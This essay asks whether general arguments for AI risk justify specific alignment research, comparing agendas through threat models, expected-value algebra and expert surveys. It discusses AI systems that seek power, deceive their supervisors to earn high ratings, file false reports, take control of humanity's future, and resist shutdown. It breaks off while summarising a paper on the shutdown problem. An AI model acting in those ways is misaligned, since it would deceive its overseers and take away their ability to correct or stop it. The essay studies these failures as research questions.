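# Do general arguments for AI risk justify specific alignment research?

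## What the general arguments say and what a research agenda is

An argument for AI risk is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could do enormous harm, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. People who become convinced that AI could be catastrophic often go straight to funding alignment research or taking it up as a career. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, which introduces an interview with one of the Oxford institute's researchers, the classic arguments had motivated millions of dollars of philanthropic spending and many career changes.

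Suppose a donor accepts that AI could be catastrophic, and three researchers ask her for two years' salary. They want to build a detector that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer) and flags the answers in which the model is lying. She can be fully convinced of the danger and still not know whether lying is what will go wrong, whether a detector that works on this year's models will work on the ones that matter, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. She therefore needs more than the general argument for AI risk to justify funding the project.

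She has many other proposals to choose from. Arb Research, a research consultancy, sorted a year of technical safety work into about 70 research agendas for its *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists priorities ranging from evaluating models and assessing the risk of losing control of them to specifying, designing and verifying new systems. If the donor believes only that AI is dangerous, she so far has the same reason to fund each of these proposals.

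### Two arguments that AI deserves attention

The simplest case for working on AI rests on the size of its effects. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, called it the "AI is a big deal" argument and set it out roughly as follows:

1. Effects that carry forward to future generations are likely to matter more, ethically, than effects on today's world alone.
2. Technological progress will probably make the future very different from the present.
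3. Among the technologies that could bring especially large changes, AI stands out.
4. Therefore working on AI is a very good way to influence the future, and people should try to shape its development for the better.

Garfinkel accepts much of this argument but rejects the last step, because a technology can transform the world without anyone having an early chance to steer the result. None of the premises is about harm, so someone who expects AI to go very well could accept the whole argument.

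Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, defended a darker claim. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.) Humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If they build AIs that surpass them at those tasks and don't want to obey them, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Hence Ngo's name for it, the second species argument. He claims that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

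1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, so that they aim at outcomes we would not want.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo supports the second premise by arguing that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and that goals learned there will sometimes grow in scope. For the third, he argues that human desires are complex and that the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. He is most confident in the first premise, followed by the fourth, the third and then the second. He concedes that his reasoning about AI goals may have relied too heavily on anthropomorphism.

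A longer version of the same worry comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It turns on the idea that power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong objective has a reason to acquire power and to keep people from taking it away. Carlsmith's six premises, all about the period to 2070, are these:

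1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in deployment, than to build systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy.
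4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will scale until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise is conditional on those before it, so the probability of the whole is a product:

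P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5)

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He called it subjective and highly unstable. Some of the premises combine several claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps these premises onto narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in deployment. Experiments on existing models can provide evidence for or against a claim like that.

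No factor in the product covers what anyone might do about the risk, and Carlsmith says he does not address which interventions are available or how they compare with work on other issues. But the donor needs to know how much paying for the detector would reduce the probability of catastrophe. That reduction can be negligible when the risk is 10% and worth having when the risk is 1%. Ngo draws a modest conclusion, that people should at the very least put serious effort into understanding the arguments, how strong they are and what anyone could do about the risk. By then he had left full-time technical safety research for a PhD on the arguments themselves, which he considered more valuable and more neglected.

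### From general to specific arguments

Sam Clarke (2021), in *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*, placed arguments of this sort on a spectrum from general to specific. (Longtermists hold that effects on the far future matter most.) The more detail an argument gives about what AI development looks like and exactly how it threatens the future, the more specific it is.

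Clarke's example of a highly general argument has two steps. Transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, could plausibly arrive this century. If it does, it is probably one of our best bets for improving the long-term future. His highly specific argument starts with the same first step, then adds that a scenario broadly like the one in Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* is plausible, and that most of the value of the long-term future is lost in that scenario. Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a society that slowly loses control as AI systems pursue measurable proxies for what people want. He also described AI systems that seek influence for themselves until people can no longer correct them.

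One commenter doubted that even this is highly specific, since Christiano describes two different scenarios and leaves a lot unspecified. That seems fair, because the donor could not tell from his essay which test her detector should pass.

Clarke puts Ngo and Carlsmith somewhere between the ends. Ngo argues that AI takeover is plausible, which is only one of the possible risks from advanced AI, and he doesn't defend any particular variety of takeover. Carlsmith's report is similar. For someone choosing between projects, both arguments are still general, because very different technical faults could cause the same takeover. Carlsmith describes two such faults. A system may pursue a flawed proxy for what its designers want, or training may select a system that scores well by the designers' criteria while it pursues something else, a fault that a better proxy would do little to fix.

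Clarke thought the distinction mattered for this kind of choice. If the strongest arguments for working on AI are very general, they favour a broad portfolio of work, whereas arguments that pick out a class of threat models favour concentrating on that class. He thought the strongest case available was fairly general. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that general arguments leave people with very little idea of how to solve the problem.

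### What a research agenda consists of

Alignment research deals with one kind of failure among several. In a talk on his report, Carlsmith (2022) compared an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who cleverly steals the company's money. The presenter lacks competence, whereas the thief is competent but is trying to do the wrong thing. Misalignment in an AI system is the second kind of failure. Carlsmith lists three ways to prevent it from leading the system to try to gain power: shape the system's objectives, limit its capabilities, or control the circumstances it encounters. Alignment research mostly concerns the objectives, though plenty of technical safety work addresses the other two.

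A research agenda is a connected set of problems and methods that a group pursues for a stated purpose. In practice, the boundaries are unclear. Arb Research grouped papers by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Its most coherent example is the AI company Anthropic's work on circuits, the small functional parts of a neural network. Its least coherent is "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models' outputs, which has no leader and occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff across the industry, by Arb's rough estimate.

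A research agenda should be based on a threat model, a description of who or what causes the harm, by which steps and under which conditions. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into a development model, which covers how people arrive at AGI, and a risk model, which covers how AGI leads to catastrophe. Researchers need the risk model to find solutions and the development model to make sure the solutions apply to real systems, and both models should describe the same AGI. Shah added that the field did not yet have compelling examples of these models. His colleagues at DeepMind later reviewed published threat models, including Carlsmith's report, and DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* explains that the review was meant to help researchers better generate and prioritise research projects.

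The *Shallow Review* shows how unevenly agendas cover the failures that people have named. Its compilers matched agendas to a list of 13 core problems:

| Problem | Agendas aimed at it |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system fools its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| An agent with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification | 6 |
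| A plan sufficient to solve alignment is too complex for humans to check | 0 |

The table records best guesses, made after about two hours on each agenda, about which problems the agenda would affect if it succeeded. Many agendas count under several problems, which brings the full list to 128 entries. So the table indicates what researchers hope to solve, but it is a poor guide to how much money or talent goes into each problem.

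A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a piece of research would reduce the risk. Arb Research lists three for lie detectors. The detectors could flag suspicious behaviour in evaluations or deployment, help train deception out of a model, or support an audit before release. Each depends on people outside the research team, since a company has to run the detector and act on an alarm. Arb Research's theory of change for iterative alignment is largely a list of assumptions, including that current language models might scale to AGI and that the dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Someone who rejects those assumptions has little reason to expect the work to be enough, however well the teams do it.

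Five agendas differ enough in their threat models and methods to show how much can vary.

- Work on agents that accept shutdown, or corrigibility, starts from the observation that a system can seldom achieve its goal once someone has switched it off. Researchers look for designs that would let people stop or modify the system anyway.
- Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is the programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, for a principled mathematical theory of reasoning and decision-making. Its nearest relative in the 2025 review is "agent foundations", which seeks formal accounts of agency and optimisation as a basis for safe designs later on.
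- Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Some want to reverse-engineer the model's algorithms, while others use lighter tools and judge them on proxy tasks, which researchers can measure today and hope will track progress on a later problem that nobody can test yet.
- In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. Carlsmith's worry is that approval is itself a proxy: a sufficiently capable system could get ten out of ten by deceiving the person who gives the marks.
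- In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. The hope is that true claims are, in the limit, easier to argue for compellingly than false ones, so that people can get trustworthy work out of debaters they don't trust.

### The premises still missing

The donor needs at least six further premises to get from "AI could be catastrophic" to "fund this agenda". Strong support for one premise does not make up for another being false.

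1. Someone can name the failure that the agenda addresses, and explain in which kind of system it would arise and by which steps it would lead to serious harm.
2. Alignment research is a good way to answer that failure, given that people could also respond with laws, security measures, outside monitoring or a decision not to deploy the system.
3. The results will apply to the AI that companies actually build, which may work quite differently from the systems or mathematical models that the researchers study.
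4. Researchers can see whether they are making progress, at a point when they still have time to change course.
5. The work does no greater harm than it prevents, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous systems or by giving their developers false confidence.
6. The next unit of money or effort achieves more here than it would in the available alternatives, taking into account what other people will do anyway.

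## What a general argument for AI risk can justify

None of the six missing premises follows from the general arguments. The first unsupported step is from "AI matters enormously" to "people today can change how it turns out".

### Importance is not leverage

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well. The Englishman is right that industry will remake the world, but it is much less clear what he could do that would predictably still have a good effect today. Garfinkel found it just as hard to think what anyone could have done early in the history of electricity, the steam engine, the wheel or steel. He argued that what matters for the long term is leverage, which means finding something that could go either way and whose outcome will probably last far into the future. A technology may need to be important to offer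 that leverage, but being important isn't enough.

Two years later, answering questions online, Garfinkel explained why people could hardly have steered the earlier revolutions. His example was the move to farming some ten thousand years ago. The world consisted of many separate communities that could do little to coerce one another or make reliable promises. If farming gave a community an edge, some community would eventually adopt it, and its neighbours then had to do the same or lose influence. Farming spread even though there is some evidence that people often preferred to hunt and gather. Norms and institutions also drift. A few religious and philosophical traditions have lasted a couple of thousand years in altered form, but anyone trying to found one in the Stone Age would have had very poor odds of making it last.

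AI may be different. One person suggested to Garfinkel that the analogy gets weaker the faster AI arrives. If the first AGI became more powerful than the rest of the world, whoever had shaped its properties would have had a huge influence on the future. Garfinkel agreed. *Summary of my views on AI risk*, a sceptical essay by a researcher who works on preventing extreme suffering, argues that AI offers exceptional leverage if a single system soon gains enough power to settle which values shape the future. If power instead stays spread among many actors with different goals, shaping AI might offer no more leverage than shaping electricity would have.

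People who commented on Garfinkel's talk offered two more differences between AI and earlier technologies. A wheel has to be round to work well, but many designs of AI might become powerful, so early choices could affect which one becomes dominant. And neither farming nor industry threatened to kill everyone in an accident. Garfinkel was sympathetic to another concern, that people may hand more and more responsibility to machines until they can't take it back. But he said that if this takes a thousand years, he was not optimistic that work done today would do much to control it.

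These replies are reasonable, but they depend on how fast AI develops, how concentrated it becomes and how many designs are workable, and a general argument leaves out those details. Even if people can influence AI as a whole, it doesn't follow that a particular project will. The Englishman of 1780 might have achieved something lasting by working on factory law but nothing by designing a safer boiler.

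### Alice recruits Bob

Even if the donor is satisfied that people can influence how AI goes, she still has to choose what to do. In his reply to Clarke, Shah compared this choice with the one posed by climate change. Someone who knows only that human activity has messed up the climate has little idea how to fix it, but once they know that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, they can list some options, such as emitting less, taking the gases out of the air, or finding another way to cool the Earth.

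Shah then invented a conversation in which Alice, a safety researcher, tells Bob that AGI is decently likely within a century and will have a huge impact. Bob is persuaded, and starts to think about AGI that discriminates against people of colour and military AI that every nation has to adopt because the others have. Alice is pleased that he agrees. When he asks what he can do, she replies that AGIs mustn't pursue goals nobody intended, so he should work on learning from human feedback. Bob does so.

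In Shah's view, Alice has tricked Bob into this work rather than convinced him to do it. Given why Bob came to care, he should perhaps be campaigning against the use of AI in the military. Alice explained why he should care about one problem, then told him what to do about a different one, without noticing the change. Shah compared this to a motte and bailey, in which a person defends a modest claim when challenged, then acts on a bolder one. Here the modest claim is that AI will be a huge deal and people should influence it, and the bolder one is that Bob should work on learning from human feedback. That may even be the best use of Bob's time, but the dialogue gives him no grounds for thinking so.

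Magnus Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply*, criticised a similar jump among altruists, from the premise that AI will dominate the future to the view that the best response is technical safety research aimed at scenarios where AI capabilities rise rapidly. Vinding thinks that view may be reasonable, but that the premise is compatible with many others. "AI" could mean machine-learning software, emulations of human brains, or people who have upgraded their brains until we would call the result artificial. "Dominate" could mean holding most of the power in an elected government, or holding power limited only by physics. The change could take centuries. Someone could accept the premise because they expect emulated brains to run the world around 2300, and so have little use for a detector that reads language models.

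### Why higher stakes don't rank agendas

A tempting answer to Shah is that with so much at stake, Bob can hardly go wrong. Some simple algebra shows why he can. Let S be the loss in a catastrophe, in any unit you like, and let d be the amount by which an agenda lowers the probability of that catastrophe. The expected value of the agenda, before costs, is

V = S × d

For two agendas that would help prevent the same catastrophe, the ratio of their values is

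V₁ / V₂ = (S × d₁) / (S × d₂) = d₁ / d₂

S cancels when the donor compares the two agendas. If someone persuades her that the catastrophe would be ten times worse than she thought, both agendas become ten times more valuable, and she is no closer to choosing between them.

Say that three researchers ask her for the same amount of money. The first wants to build the lie detector and the second wants to study debate. The third has a method for making models more obedient that would also help companies build dangerous systems sooner. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

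| Project | d | Value if S = 1 million | Value if S = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | +2 in 100,000 | +20 | +200 |
| Debate | +1 in 100,000 | +10 | +100 |
| Obedience method | −3 in 100,000 | −30 | −300 |

The detector is twice as good as debate in both columns. The obedience method does harm in both, and does more harm when the stakes are higher. A donor who looked only at S would have had no reason to prefer one of the three over the others.

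In practice she won't know d, and often she won't know even its sign. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 2 in 100,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by 3 in 100,000. The expected change is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so no value of S will make the project worth paying for. The sign can also depend on her goals. *Summary of my views on AI risk* raises the possibility that alignment isn't "robustly positive" for someone who wants to reduce future suffering.

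Learning that the total risk is 10% rather than 5% would help her only a little, because a lie detector can lower only the part of the risk that comes from systems that lie. To find out how large that part is, she needs an argument about lying.

S does matter when two agendas address different catastrophes or different futures, because the donor then has to compare S₁ × d₁ with S₂ × d₂. Vinding discusses the argument that people should prepare for very rapid AI progress because more is at stake if it happens. If three times as much is at stake in the rapid scenario, but research is five times as likely to avert the disaster in the gradual one, the money should go to the gradual one. Vinding isn't convinced that the stakes are higher in the rapid scenario, since some set of values could become permanently entrenched during slow development too. He also suspects that slow development leaves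 a better chance of success and less chance of accidental harm. He doesn't claim that people should therefore concentrate on gradual scenarios, only that it isn't obvious they should concentrate on rapid ones. To settle the question, the donor would have to compare particular futures in some detail, and she would then no longer be relying on a general argument.

High stakes can also affect how much she sets aside for AI. Considered on its own, a project is worth funding when S × d is greater than its cost c. For a given positive d, a larger S makes that condition easier to meet and helps AI projects compete with work on problems where less is at stake. Garfinkel's talk was mainly about how much of a larger budget to bet on AI, and the general arguments do matter for that decision.

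### Paying to find out

General arguments also give people a good reason to pay for information. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 10% chance that a research programme is useful. If it is, the benefit is worth 100 to her, and if it isn't, she gets nothing. The full programme costs 20. Funding it outright is worth

0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10

so she should refuse. Now suppose that a pilot study costs 1 and would reveal, without error, whether the programme is useful. Nine times in ten she learns that it is useless and stops. One time in ten she goes ahead and gains 100 − 20 = 80. Starting with the pilot is worth

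0.1 × 80 − 1 = +7

The programme and her opinion of it haven't changed, but she gains because she can now stop before spending the 20. It would be worth spending up to 8 on a pilot that gives her that option. For the detector, the pilot might be two months of experiments, or just a week in which the researchers write down exactly which failure they expect and how the detector would catch it. That week alone could settle whether to continue.

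Real pilots make mistakes. Say a pilot gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the programme is useful. The donor will then see a good result in 26% of cases: 8% in which the programme is useful and the pilot is right, and 18% in which the programme is useless and the pilot is wrong. Because the programme costs a fifth of the possible benefit, she should go ahead only if a good result raises the chance of usefulness above 20%. The value of the pilot falls quickly as it gets less accurate:

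| How often the pilot is right | Chance of a good result | Chance the programme is useful, given a good result | Value of running the pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% | 100% | +7 |
| 80% | 26% | 31% | +1.8 |
| 70% | 34% | 21% | −0.8 |
| 60% | 42% | 14% | −1 |

At 70%, a good result barely justifies the programme, but the gain is too small to cover the cost of the pilot. At 60%, even a good result leaves the chance of usefulness below 20%. The donor would refuse the programme whatever the result, so the pilot would cost her 1 without affecting her decision.

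She does worse still if every programme passes the pilot and she takes each pass at face value. She then pays for both the pilot and the programme, and the value drops to −11. This could easily happen with the lie detector. The researchers might test it on a current model that they have instructed to lie, and it might do very well there whether or not it would catch a later system that hides its aims without instruction.

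A pilot also takes time, and if companies deploy the dangerous systems while it is running, the programme may come too late to do much good. If the delay reduces the benefit from 100 to 30, even the perfect pilot is worth 0.1 × (30 − 20) − 1 = 0. Fast AI progress therefore weakens the case for running a pilot first, but it doesn't strengthen the case for funding the programme without one.

If the benefit is 1,000 instead of 100, funding the programme without a pilot is worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 20 = +80. A general argument that the stakes are high enough can therefore justify funding a programme that will probably fail, provided it really has a 10% chance of working. Running a perfect pilot first is still better, at 0.1 × 980 − 1 = +97. And if the donor has 20 to spend and ten such programmes to choose from, higher stakes raise the value of all ten, which doesn't help the donor choose between them.

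### Caring first, choosing later

Clarke had a good answer to the story of Alice and Bob, which was to separate motivation ("why should I care?") from action ("if I do care, what should I do?"). Most people aren't yet convinced that AI deserves priority, and he wanted them to hear general arguments first because he thought those were the strongest. People who hear about one particular disaster too early may find it implausible and dismiss the whole subject. He had heard people cite disagreement over which scenarios are plausible as if it refuted every case for working on AI, when it only counts against the specific ones. But he accepted Shah's point about Bob, that anyone who decides to work on AI because of a specific problem should try to fix that problem, whatever others in the field say needs doing.

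Shah had conceded from the start that the general argument is the one most likely to be correct, and he thought it could motivate people to look for specific arguments. Someone who notices that the Earth is warming, but has never heard of the greenhouse effect, has good reason to find out why before trying to fix it. By the end of the exchange, the two of them more or less agreed, and neither defended Alice's shortcut.

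Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, gave similar advice after making one of the best-known general arguments, a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Karnofsky (2021) ended the series with *Call to vigilance* rather than a call to action, because there were too many open questions about which actions help and which do harm. He asked readers to take whatever robustly good steps they could and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later. He suggested learning about AI, science and relevant policy, moving into a career that might become useful, and getting to know others with the same concern. Vinding likewise recommends building flexible resources, such as money to spend once people know more, and working on the values and institutions that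 surround AI development.

This advice is cautious, and it applies only for a limited time. Five of the fifteen years in Karnofsky's shorter forecast have passed. Anyone still only preparing in 2026 must believe that the important decisions are some way off, and that belief also needs support.

Clarke's suggestion of a broad portfolio also has some merit. When the donor can't tell which failure will occur, spreading the money makes it less likely that all of it goes to a problem that never arises. Some research organisations now do this deliberately. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of a new nonprofit called Resolution, discussed its "portfolio of neglected research bets" with Tom Reed on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in June 2026. But the donor must also judge what goes into the portfolio. If she had funded all three projects in the earlier table, the total would have been 20 + 10 − 30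 = 0. With a portfolio she can be less sure about each project, but she still needs some reason to think that each d is positive.

### High stakes and few people

Despite his doubts, Garfinkel favoured work on AI. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of improving the distant future. But he thought AI safety and AI governance were well ahead of most areas because they at least had plausible ways to do so, and hardly anyone was working on them. He had come to worry less about accidents and more about conflict between great powers, and he admitted that this change might be an example of "justification drift". He now runs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose stated mission is to help decision-makers navigate the transition to advanced AI. In its 2025 annual report, he wrote that its work "has never been more important". So Garfinkel took a general case for working on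 AI seriously and acted on it, but ended up outside alignment research.

In 2018 he counted fewer than a hundred people in the world who worked on technical safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. By 2025, AI safety organisations had roughly 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in the field, about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. This leaves out many people at universities and companies who do safety research under another name. Any such count also depends heavily on definitions. For example, Arb Research's estimate for iterative alignment alone, more than 500, would make up most of the technical total.

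Neglect is a better argument than high stakes for ranking agendas, because it affects d. The first few researchers on a problem can take the easiest questions, and later arrivals tend to add less. A crude way to write this is

d ≈ k / N

where d is now the difference one more researcher makes, N is the number already at work, and k reflects how much progress the problem allows. If k stays the same while N grows from 100 to 1,100, each newcomer makes an eleventh of the difference. But a small N is no evidence that k is large. A problem may have few researchers because nobody has any idea how to start on it, and if the work does more harm than good, k is negative and a small N makes matters worse.

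N also has to be estimated for the specific agenda. Someone who takes up iterative alignment can't appeal to the neglect of AI safety as a whole. At the other extreme, Arb found no agenda for the problem that a sufficient alignment plan may be too complex for humans to check. The lack of one could mean that the problem is a good opportunity or that it is hopeless, and only someone who has thought about how to attack it can judge which.

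A defender of the detector might still argue that, with the whole future at stake, even a minuscule chance of success is enough. Philosophers call the standard worry about this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow. You are almost certain he's lying. But however small a chance you give him, he can name a reward large enough to outweigh your doubts, and if you simply multiply the probability by the reward, you will hand over the wallet.

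Defenders of AI safety often reply, reasonably, that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Carlsmith put it above 10%. A reader responding to *Summary of my views on AI risk* doubted that anyone could be even 95% certain that the risk from misaligned AI was below 1%. But even if the risk is 10%, d, the change that the donor's grant would make, could be one in a million or less.

A small d is not in itself a reason to refuse to fund research. A voter in a national election has a tiny chance of deciding the result, but nobody considers voting a Pascal's mugging. She knows how officials count votes, so she knows that her vote helps her candidate and has a rough idea of how much. A small d for research can be just as well founded if someone can describe how the work would lead to fewer disasters. It becomes a problem when its only support is a feeling that there must be at least a one-in-a-million chance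 of doing some good. There may be an equally good reason to see a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm. With 8 billion lives at stake, either chance amounts to 8,000 lives in expectation, and the donor can't tell whether her money is more likely to save them or lose them.

Garfinkel thought the case for working on nuclear war and pandemics was stronger in one respect, because people can put a rough lower limit on the danger. Nuclear war has almost happened and could plausibly happen this century, and it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover. He could find no equally confident limit for AI, though he still thought it might be the most promising area to work on. But even with a firm lower limit on the danger of nuclear war, a donor wouldn't know whether to pay for arms-control talks or food stores. She would also have to know how the war might start and what people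 would die of afterwards. To judge the lie detector, she needs the same sort of account of a system that lies.

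## Naming the failure: the case of AI that resists shutdown

If the donor's researchers tell her only that they want to make AI safer, no experiment could show that they are on the wrong track. They could instead predict that training will teach models to file false reports, because false reports sometimes earn better marks, and that the models will keep filing them after release. She can then ask whether models do this, under what conditions, and whether the detector catches them. She may learn that models don't do this and decide not to fund the work.

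Resistance to shutdown is one of the most carefully studied ways an AI system could fail. Philosophers have debated it and proved theorems about it, several teams have tested current models for it, and one group has developed a training method to prevent it. But it is only one of many proposed failures, and researchers disagree about which to expect.

### Six arguments and the research they call for

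At a conference in 2019, Ngo was struck by how much the attendees' reasons for worrying about AI differed. Until then he had taken those reasons for facets of one idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* he separated them into six arguments, and claimed that a person could believe any one of them without believing the others. Ngo didn't assign research to each, but a rough match isn't hard to make:

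| Argument | What goes wrong | Research it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisers are dangerous | A superintelligent AI maximises a goal that leaves out most of what people value, and takes control too fast for anyone to correct it | Theories of agents that accept correction, or of designs that don't maximise anything |
| Target loading | Developers know which goal they want, but training produces a system with a different one | Tests of how learned goals carry over to new situations, and interpretability |
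| Prosaic alignment | AIs built with familiar methods run the economy, and their decisions become too complex for people to judge | Debate, and other ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors |
| Human safety | No person or group could hold absolute power for very long without their values going wrong | Work on institutions and on how values change, with little machine learning in it |
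| Misuse and vulnerabilities | People use obedient AI to make weapons, entrench a dictatorship or attack infrastructure | Security, limits on access, and international agreements |
| Large impacts | Nothing specific: AI will transform the world, or AIs will replace humans as the most intelligent species | More investigation |

Someone persuaded by the misuse argument has little reason to fund the lie detector, since a dictator's AI may be honest with the dictator. The prosaic argument also implies that a method that works may go unused if it slows development too much, because companies that slow down to align their systems fall behind companies that don't.

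Ngo later came to see the arguments about maximisers, target loading and prosaic alignment, together with the stronger version of the argument from large impacts, as aspects of the second species argument, and he stopped counting human safety as an AI safety problem. Merging the arguments may make a better case for worrying about AI, but it doesn't help the donor much, because a system that improves itself within days requires very different preparations from many business systems that humans gradually stop understanding over decades. Not everyone has settled on one argument, either. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* begins with the argument that competent agents will have the wrong goals, which alone takes four steps and has its own counterarguments.

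In the 2019 essay, Ngo also asked for more descriptions of how people would deploy AI and what would then go wrong. He wanted each research agenda to state which problem it addresses and which assumptions it needs to succeed. A donor could reasonably ask for that on a single page before funding anything.

### Which failures researchers expect

In August 2020 Clarke, with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, sent a survey to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 of them answered. The three published the results in 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was the cause:

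- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and the systems later fail catastrophically.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median answer for each scenario fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. But respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. For the single hostile system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds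 on a fair die).

Disagreement on this scale matters a great deal to a donor. If the total risk is 10% and an agenda would completely prevent a scenario that accounts for 12% of it, the agenda removes 1.2 percentage points of risk. If the scenario accounts for 70%, the agenda removes 7 points and is worth nearly six times as much. Informed researchers gave both of these shares in answer to the same question.

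The median respondent put half of the total risk on the three scenarios that involve misaligned systems, so even complete success at alignment might leave about half the risk. Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the scenario with a single hostile system.

Field (2025) surveyed a broader group of AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but they disagreed about what the danger is. About 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.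 On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with the claim about turning AIs off was 2.93 among academics and 1.29 among safety researchers.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains some of the scepticism, and 63% of his respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind most worries about shutdown. He may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. His sample contains only a handful of safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. He also didn't ask anyone to divide the risk among scenarios, so his results don't update the figures from 2020.

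Surveys that ask only about the likelihood of extinction are even less help in choosing an agenda. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven said he regretted taking part in a large survey by AI Impacts because it asked about human extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

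### When the reasons change

Garfinkel uses "justification drift" to describe people keeping a conclusion while their reasons for it change. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traced such changes across the field. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom concentrated on alignment, assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. His argument relied on this jump to explain how one system could overpower everyone else and why people couldn't learn to align AI by trial and error. Christiano and Grace later argued that misaligned AI could take control of the future even if progress was gradual. Others turned to misuse or war, which needn't involve misalignment. Adamczewski wanted people to say which of these arguments actually motivated them.

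Ngo thought that when people's arguments for a conclusion changed but the conclusion stayed the same, this was a warning sign of motivated reasoning. Wei Dai, who had been in these discussions since the early days, thought this was unfair to the founders of the field. He said that concerns about flaws in human values and competition between AI projects had existed from the start, but had been emphasised less or never clearly written up. Ngo apologised if he had seemed to target the early advocates, and offered three explanations for the change. New people might have joined because of the old arguments and then replaced those arguments with new ones, the original advocates might have changed their minds, or others might have misread the original advocates. He thought the first two were weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, and doubted that any one explanation accounted for the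 whole change.

Ngo defended the field with a comparison borrowed from Beth Barnes, another safety researcher. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have worried that states would use such weapons deliberately, that one might go off by accident, that the chain reaction might be far larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. A movement whose members gave these different reasons would still have been right to worry.

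That seems a good defense of the general argument, but it doesn't carry over to research agendas, because a better lock on the weapon helps prevent accidents and does nothing about a deliberate strike. An agenda that began as an answer to a sudden jump in capabilities needs a new justification if its researchers no longer expect that jump. The donor might ask them when they adopted their current reason for the work and what they changed about it then.

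### From a useful goal to an unstoppable agent

People who hear that AI could be catastrophic often answer that someone could just switch it off. The usual reply is that a capable system might not let them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines whether this reply has enough support to do its job in an argument for existential risk. Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks it has to establish that it is difficult to design an agent that

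1. shuts down on request in circumstances where its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe,
2. doesn't try to prevent such requests, and
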